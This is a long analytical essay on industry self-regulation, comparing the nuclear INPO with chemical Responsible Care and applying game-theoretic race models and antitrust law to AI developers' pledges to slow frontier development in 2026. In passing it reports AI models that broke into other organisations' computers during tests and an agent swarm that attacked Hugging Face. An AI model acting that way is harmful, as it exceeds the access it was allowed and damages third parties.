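After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the owners of American reactors feared that one more accident anywhere would end the industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from how the industry saw its position.

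INPO sent teams of 15 to 20 people, some on loan from other power companies, to spend about two weeks at each plant. They watched control room and maintenance work, interviewed staff and compared what they saw with the institute's written standards. INPO then rated the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It kept the ratings from the public. Once a year, however, it gathered the chief executives and showed them every plant's rating, so executives with poor ratings had to face colleagues whose businesses they were endangering.

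The ratings also affected what a plant paid the industry's mutual insurer, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Rees describes, pressure from peers achieved little until the Commission acted. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, made few changes. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two most senior executives soon left.

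A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation in 1980 and one or two by 1990. The drop was not all due to INPO, since the Commission had also tightened its rules and operators had gained experience. Neither body noticed that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio until workers found a large cavity there in 2002.

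### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a safety programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept its guiding principles and follow six codes containing more than 100 practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. But they reported on their own progress, no outsider checked the reports, and in the early years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

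In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme improved faster than other companies. They used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than was usual in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because they gained most from a respectable label that nobody checked.

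The label seems to have repaired some of the industry's shared reputation, although its members cut pollution no faster than other companies did. Barnett and King found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the share prices of others.

In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that the programme had raised pollution at members' plants by about 16%, but in a second study they found that it had prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One explanation is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while slow pollution attracts little attention. AI developers may similarly be more willing to police one another over security breaches than over harms that nobody can trace.

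### What separated the two bodies

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Accident that prompted it | Three Mile Island | Bhopal |
| Written standards | Yes | Yes |
| Who checked | Visiting teams that included staff of other companies | Each company reported on itself |
| Result of doing badly | A low rating in front of peers, dearer insurance and possible closure by the regulator | Little or nothing from the association |
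| Competition between members | Weak, since most were local monopolies | Strong |

Both industries had suffered a frightening accident and written detailed standards, and in each the firms shared a reputation, so none of these factors can explain why the results differed. The possible explanations that remain are the inspections, the penalties and the lack of competition.

Inspections and penalties can make it unprofitable for a company to skip a safety precaution. Suppose a precaution costs a company $5 million a year and earns it $1 million by improving the industry's reputation. If nobody checks, the company gains $4 million by skipping the precaution and claiming to have taken it. If inspectors catch four out of five such companies, any penalty above $5 million makes taking the precaution more profitable on average. A higher insurance premium or a few weeks with the plant closed could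 cost the company as much as a fine.

Weak competition also helped INPO. Most power companies could recover the cost of safety from their customers, and they lost no business by teaching a neighbour how to run a reactor, whereas a chemical company that spent more than its rivals might lose sales to them. Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, but Peach Bottom suggests the threat of closure did. The study of ISO 14001 described earlier gives some evidence that inspections work, because certified factories had regular outside audits and spent less time breaking the law.

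AI developers are few, like the reactor owners, but they compete at least as hard as the chemical companies.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the six firms agreed to warn one another about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and newly found model abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

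Such warnings are easier to exchange than most safety work. A trick that gets past one developer's safeguards often works on another's, so a company that shares what it finds can expect something useful in return. The warnings are a club good, and a member that never contributed would risk losing its rivals' goodwill. But a member that discovers an embarrassing fault in its own model can keep quiet, because the Forum has no inspectors. The Forum also doesn't rate its members or penalise those that ignore a warning, so it lacks the features that distinguished INPO from Responsible Care.

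The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages, pays outside researchers for work such as testing models for biological and hacking risks. Philanthropists helped pay the fund's first $10 million. If the Forum's six members had split that amount among themselves, each would have paid about $1.7 million. Coefficient Giving expected to commit about 100 times as much as the whole fund in 2026 alone.

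### How well companies kept their earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises at the White House, and nine more companies signed later. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models, protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and publish their models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on specific criteria drawn from the promises, giving credit only for what the companies had disclosed publicly.

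The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the scores could be too low. It is also hard to tell how much the pledge changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed it, whereas King and Lenox could compare members with non-members.

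At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to say which risks would be intolerable and what it would do if it could not keep them within limits. More companies signed later. xAI had published only a draft by the February deadline. It then missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it published in August.

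*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from each of the 12 would have reached 52%. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would accept, said at what level of AI capability they would pause development, or searched systematically for dangers they had not yet thought of.

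These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may still ignore or change a good one. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the other signatories had no way to penalise it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body, which TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would check them for hacking ability, biological dangers and deceptive behaviour. Independent experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. Start-ups and universities would be exempt. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a model in the United States.

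His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private and funded by its members' fees, but the law requires most brokers to belong to it. It can fine them or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules.

The AI version so far lacks that government backing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The three companies then went ahead on their own.

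The most detailed account of their plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. A Chinese summary by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four main functions:

1. Support outside testing of models before release.
2. Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
3. Spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.
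4. Certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how to divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already does some testing. The companies considered several well-known people to lead the Authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though some had not yet been approached. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR.

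The companies have announced no budget. Hassabis wrote in July that funding would need to be substantial and come mostly from industry, to pay for skilled staff and the computing power for large tests (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). A body that depends on three companies for its money would find it hard to fail one of their models. Fixing fees several years ahead would reduce this pressure, as would requiring any company that leaves to keep paying for a time.

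Reports have conflicted on whether the Authority already exists. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Neither source describes a body in operation, so the Authority is best treated as a plan until its founders announce that it has opened. Its enforcement powers are also undecided, and without any it would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

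### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the commitment's four measures, which the text calls layers of controls and audits. On 3 December the companies and officials agreed on dates for the measures (CNA, 2026).

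| Measure | What the company must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that faults are fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
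| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that faults are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company faces no penalty for missing these dates. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. After the companies had accepted the dates, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still quoted a description of the Accord as nonbinding. The FTC can, however, act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might pursue a signatory that falsely advertised its compliance.

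The reactor owners knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close their plants. AI developers have less to fear from the federal government if the Accord fails, because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked. They face a more immediate threat from state laws and lawsuits.

The Accord includes an outside check, which Responsible Care lacked for years. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the four measures only require the findings to go to a committee of the company's own board. INPO also kept its ratings from the public, but it showed them to every other chief executive. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They could copy INPO by having their auditors use one scale and comparing the results at those meetings.

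AI Central complains that the companies promised only what they already do. This is probably an exaggeration, since in December they still needed a deadline for hiring auditors. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the free-market Cato Institute, describes the Accord as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

### The Paris declaration

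On 9 November several governments and companies signed a broader text at a meeting convened by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. The Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This goes further than promises about released products, and many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

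The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation results, except for sensitive details, in a standard format and to create a public collection of tests and findings. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The wording is weaker on the subjects that would burden developers most. The signatories will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. They recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, but they do not set one up.

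The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked means of enforcement. The published versions also differ. The Dutch version lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The Canadian page also lists fewer countries and adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI, but according to that page the text was still open to new endorsements.

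Most developers have joined some of these arrangements and stayed out of others. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority | White House Accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Planning it | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Member | Planning it | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Member | Planning it | Signed | Not listed |
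| Meta | Member | Not expected in the first round | Signed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Member | Not among the planners | Did not sign | Signed |
| xAI | Outside | Not among the planners | Signed | Not listed |
| Mistral | Outside | Not among the planners | Did not sign | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Outside | Not among the planners | Did not sign | Not listed |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column, and no Chinese developer has joined any of the four. These gaps matter more for restraint on dangerous releases, which one outsider can undo, than for sharing information, where each additional member helps. Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part.

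### The charge of capture

Critics suspect that the largest developers want rules that only they can afford. Suppose a rule required audits and tests that cost $50 million a year, regardless of the company's size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 25%. The rule would protect the larger company from competition even if it did nothing for safety.

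In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The blog AI Central attributes the same motive to the Accord, which says it may make sense to turn the four measures into law. The signatories would then have written the rules and complied with them before anyone else had to. AI Central also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors.

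Safety rules can benefit established companies even if many of the rules' supporters are sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. The institute compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and established AI companies to the bootleggers. It proposes letting several private bodies compete to write rules. This would stop any one group of companies from controlling the rules, but developers could then choose the most lenient body.

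Some of the facts fit the charge poorly. The leaders of Meta and Nvidia, two of the richest companies in the industry, opposed a new regulator. Cohere itself signed the Paris declaration. Hassabis would also exempt start-ups, although a small company that caught up with the leading developers would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. The Authority will be easier to judge once its founders decide who sets the threshold for testing. If the three largest developers set it alone, smaller rivals will have good reason to distrust it.

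Supporters of an industry body reply that no public body has the skill or money to do the job. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has enough resources for increasingly complex tests. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving the agency without a permanent head (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

This describes the United States better than Britain. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help industry develop common practices without seeking to make them compulsory. Its record shows that a government can build the necessary skill if it chooses to pay for it.

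A lack of public money is also a weak argument for letting companies run the inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees it charges the companies it regulates, but those companies do not choose its inspectors. Such fees would be coercive in the sense used here, but developers could voluntarily pay evaluators together, as suggested earlier.

AI companies would probably need independent inspectors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could borrow engineers from one power company to inspect another because the two seldom competed. AI companies compete directly, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn secrets worth far more than the inspection.

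## Agreements between rival developers to slow down

None of the industry bodies and pledges described so far limits how fast a developer may build more capable models. Such a limit is a weakest-link good, so one developer that doesn't slow down can undo it. A developer may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it will lose customers and influence if it slows down alone. Economists have modelled this choice as a race.

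### The 2016 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability score and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from that score. The team with the highest result wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

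Suppose two teams know each other's scores and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. It will do so if winning is worth more to it than the (1 − *e*)*s* it gets from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore win only by keeping *s* at or below 0.2/*e*. If *e* is 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If its lead were 0.1, the chance would be 80%.

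In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, more teams and greater enmity can increase the danger of an AI disaster. Better information can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. But each team in the model chooses its safety level once, whereas real developers can watch one another and adjust.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

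Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Their model uses these symbols:

- *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Each firm's speed can be anything from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
- *X* is the safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety work can handle. It advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1.
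- *D* is how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.
- λ is the hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives. It is zero while *D* is zero or negative, and it stays level or rises as *D* grows above zero.
- α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Firm 1 earns *e* to the power (α*A*₁ − β*A*₂) per year, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.
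- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values later profits. It must be larger than α − β.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms are pacing if both advance at speed *g* along the safety threshold, and pacing carries no risk. If both race, they move another 1 − *g* above the threshold each year.

For an example, let *g* be 0.5, α 0.4, β 0.2 and *r* 0.3, with a constant hazard whenever *D* is above zero. These numbers are invented, and only show how the model works. Each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β, or 0.2, if both race and half that if both pace. The value of each path, in years of the firm's initial profit, is:

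Pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

Racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)) = 1 / (0.1 + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which means about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year. If the hazard rises with *D*, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

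### Why a better joint outcome is not enough

Both firms can end up racing even when both prefer pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.15, above the cutoff, and each firm must choose one speed and keep it forever. The table shows what the choice is worth to a firm, again in years of initial profit.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5 | 2.2 |
| Firm races | 6.7 | 4 |

Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 4, when each could have had 5 if both had slowed down. Slowing down together is not an equilibrium, because either firm could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

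Pacing can become an equilibrium when the firms can respond to each other. Suppose each firm paces while the two are level but races to catch up if the other pulls ahead. A firm that pulls ahead then faces a racing rival, so it gets 4, which is less than it would have got by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that these strategies sustain pacing whenever the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the same cutoff as before.

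However, racing is also an equilibrium at this hazard. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens would get only 2.2 by pacing, so it races too. The outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the yearly hazard exceeds a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.2 in the example. A firm has to pace for two years to give up one unit of capability. Each firm gives up 0.2 of growth in total if both do this, but a firm that does it alone gives up 0.4 because its rival keeps advancing. Either way, the firm avoids two years of hazard, provided it stays ahead of its rival. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile once two years of hazard exceed 0.4, which means a yearly hazard above 0.2.

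| Effective hazard | In the example | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Under 9.5% | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.2 | 9.5% to 18% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.2 | Over 18% | Only pacing |

The first row is the most worrying because, at a hazard of 0.05, the firms would race despite a 39% chance of causing a disaster within ten years.

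Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth while they wait for it. If *g* were 0.75, both cutoffs in the example would fall by half. The firms must also start close enough to the threshold. At a hazard of 0.15, they will pause only if safety work can catch up within about a year. After roughly a year of racing, they would be too far above the threshold for waiting to be worthwhile, so they would keep racing.

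### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, *L*, between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can see it. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive.

In the example, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.15 if the delay is at most about three years. At 0.11, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the longest workable delay is about six months. Below 0.1 the firms cannot sustain pacing at all, and at 0.2 or above they can sustain it whatever the delay.

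Information therefore has a different effect than in the 2016 model, where a team that saw its rival's progress could only decide how much risk to take. In this model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, which makes cheating less worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before release.

They also assume that a model creates no risk until its developer releases it. This is hard to reconcile with events in 2026, when several models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

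### What the model leaves out

The model has only two firms. With more firms, the fastest would still set the risk for everyone, and each firm would have more rivals to monitor. A third firm that ignored the arrangement could leave the other two with the lowest payoff in the table.

Fudenberg and Koh also count the firms' lost profits but not the harm to everyone else. With that harm included, the public would want pacing at a hazard well below 0.1, where these firms would race. They note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about wider losses.

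The model also assumes that safety work advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, firms can spend more on it, and some of it requires experiments on the newest AI systems. Because the model fixes a top speed for development, it leaves out recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. A firm that gained a lead this way might extend it before anyone could respond.

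Finally, the model assumes that both firms know the hazard and where the threshold is, but real developers disagree about both. A developer that puts the hazard at 0.05 will want to race, even if its rival puts it at 0.15 and is willing to slow down.

### From Anthropic's pause pledge to "Pacing the Frontier"

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change fits the payoff table, in which a firm that slows down alone does worst, but it means the policy gives the least protection when the race is closest.

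In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about its growing use of AI to develop AI. *When AI builds itself* concludes that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, a conclusion quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

Employees of the leading developers made a similar case in July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 of them had signed by mid-September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories could not commit their employers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability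 are developed in a country or worldwide. It suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international agreement.

### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined the call to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

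Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
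3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step is the agreement to slow down, and Amodei warned that parts of it would be legally difficult without government support.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day, but none accepted a specific limit on speed. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back capabilities would make pacing harder because rivals would go longer without seeing a firm's progress.

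Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company should not set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader does have a commercial interest in a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. But under the model's pacing strategy, a leader that holds back lets its rival catch up.

President Trump rejected the idea. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". The White House Accord, signed later that month, sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

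### What the companies did next

Anthropic went furthest, taking several steps on its own that Amodei (2026) described on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The partisan site Freedom Bunker, in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), reports that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

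Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period, during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not help develop later ones, except for safety work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems and wants to use the extra time to fix them.

Amodei wants a law to set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one. A company may reasonably accept a longer wait when its rivals must wait too, so the difference is a rough measure of how much competition discourages restraint.

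Six weeks is a modest sacrifice, though Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival slows down alone until the rival catches up and loses only about 1.5% of what it would have gained by racing. Firms may therefore be able to delay briefly without an agreement and lose little.

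There is little other evidence of slowing. OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September to repair its defences. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models and explained that they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's first essay. Releases are an imperfect measure of slowing, because a company can slow its research while it releases models it has already trained.

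### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's models) in a federal court in California. The four pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They cite the exchange of statements on 12 September and the employees' letter from July as evidence.

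The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. According to the Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they object to a "shortcut" in which the companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

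This distinction follows American law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but that ban does not apply to a company acting alone. Courts are wary of rivals who agree to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

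The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. Two recent rulings in other industries may help them:

- In August 2026 a federal judge let students sue 32 private colleges over their admissions practices. The National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed* reports that she treated a joint statement by some of the colleges as direct evidence of an agreement.
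- In September another judge let customers sue 12 cardboard makers that had raised prices at similar times after public announcements. According to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026), she found the timing suggestive of an agreement.

Both judges decided only that the cases could continue. The AI companies have a better defence than the colleges, because they signed no joint statement and named no limit. They also kept releasing better models, so subscribers may struggle to show they lost anything. A firmer agreement to slow down would make AI safer but be easier to challenge.

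The pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe needs no contract, since each firm only watches its rival and responds. But in the middle range of hazards, racing and pacing are both possible, so each firm needs a reason to expect the other to pace. The obvious way for firms to give each other that reason is to talk, which could expose them to a lawsuit.

Amodei had foreseen this problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* quotes him as asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not need to take part in the talks. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. A waiver would be non-coercive in the sense used here, because it would allow an agreement without requiring one. It would probably need an act of Congress, because private customers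 could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to.

No reports of a ruling in the case had appeared by early December 2026, and the government had not announced a waiver.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

With legal permission, developers could use a version of the assurance contract described earlier. Each might promise not to use any new frontier model to help build its successor for 60 days, provided every other named developer promises the same. The limit would start only when all of them had signed and admitted evaluators.

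Because the limit starts only if every firm signs, no firm has to fear slowing down alone. In the payoff table, a firm that signs gets 5 if its rival signs too. If the rival refuses, the firm gets 4, the same as if it had not signed. A firm cannot free ride by refusing, because then the limit applies to no one.

Because the contract takes effect only if every developer signs, any one of them can block it. A company with a large lead may do so, because it has more to lose if others catch up. If four signatures out of five were enough, the fifth developer could race ahead while the others held back.

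What evaluators would have to check depends on what the developers promise.

| Promise | What evaluators must see | How a developer might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back releases | Public products | Use the model internally |
| Delay a large training run | Computing use in owned and rented data centres | Split the run into smaller ones |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Records of how staff and agents use the model | Describe capability research as safety work |
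| Stay below a set level of capability | Tests of unreleased models | Test a weakened version |

A promise to hold back releases is the easiest to check, but it does the least to prevent accidents during training and testing. The waiting period deals more directly with recursive self-improvement, but evaluators would have to judge the purpose of each experiment, and much alignment research also makes models more capable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz attributes the limits on evaluators' access described earlier partly to developers' wish to protect trade secrets.

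The contract would also need a penalty for breach. If one firm's breach released its rivals from the limit, quick detection might be enough to deter it. But in the example, a firm that raced undetected while its rivals kept to the limit would gain 1.7 years' worth of initial profit. Firms would find it hard to agree on a deposit large enough to outweigh that. Courts would also refuse to enforce the contract if it broke antitrust law.

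### Developers outside the agreement

A developer that does not sign an agreement limits how long the agreement can delay AI progress. If that developer is six months behind the signatories and does not slow down, it will reach any given level of capability six months later than they would have at full speed. The agreement can therefore delay that capability by at most six months, however slowly the signatories go.

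According to Freedom Bunker's account of the November essay, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An agreement among all the American developers would therefore delay the most capable models by at most a year, which is the bottom of the range Amodei hoped for in September. If one leading American developer also stayed out, the delay would be at most a few months.

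Developers outside the agreement might slow down too, if they depend on copying the leaders. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further if they caught up. Signatories could also agree that the pledge lapses once an outsider is only, say, three months behind them. This would make it safer to sign, but would release all the signatories just when the race was closest.

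Amodei proposes slowing developers outside the agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he favours tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against model theft. Export controls are a form of state coercion, and they may make China less willing to cooperate. The state newspaper China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, described the proposal as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

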